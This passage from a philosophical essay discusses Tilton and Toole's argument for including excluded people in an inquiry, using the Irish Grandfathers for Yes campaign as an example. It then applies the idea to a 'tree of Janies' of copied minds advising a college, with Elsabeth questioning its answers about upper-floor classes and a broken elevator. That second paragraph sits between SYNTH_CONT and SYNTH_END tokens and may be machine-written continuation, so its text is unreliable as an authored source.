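Tilton and Toole therefore argue for including people in an inquiry rather than deferring to them. People who had been left out would have a continuing part in the inquiry, and their testimony would affect its direction. Tilton and Toole also want outsiders to keep speaking. Their example is Grandfathers for Yes, a group of older men who campaigned to repeal Ireland's constitutional ban on abortion. Older men were among the people most likely to support the ban, and the group could present repeal to them as sensible and compassionate, whereas young activists might have scolded them for not understanding. The campaign's success shows that the grandfathers were persuasive, but it doesn't show how much they understood about pregnancy.

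For a tree of Janies, inclusion in this sense would mean that Elsabeth helps decide which questions to put to it, reads the answers and sends them back with objections. She might begin by asking why the college schedules so many classes on the upper floors, which nobody had thought to ask the tree. This doesn't require copying her or simulating anyone's suffering, but it does mean the college can't treat the tree's first answer as final. Her inclusion also has to continue for as long as the college uses the tree, because copies of Janie made in September won't know that the elevator broke down in January.
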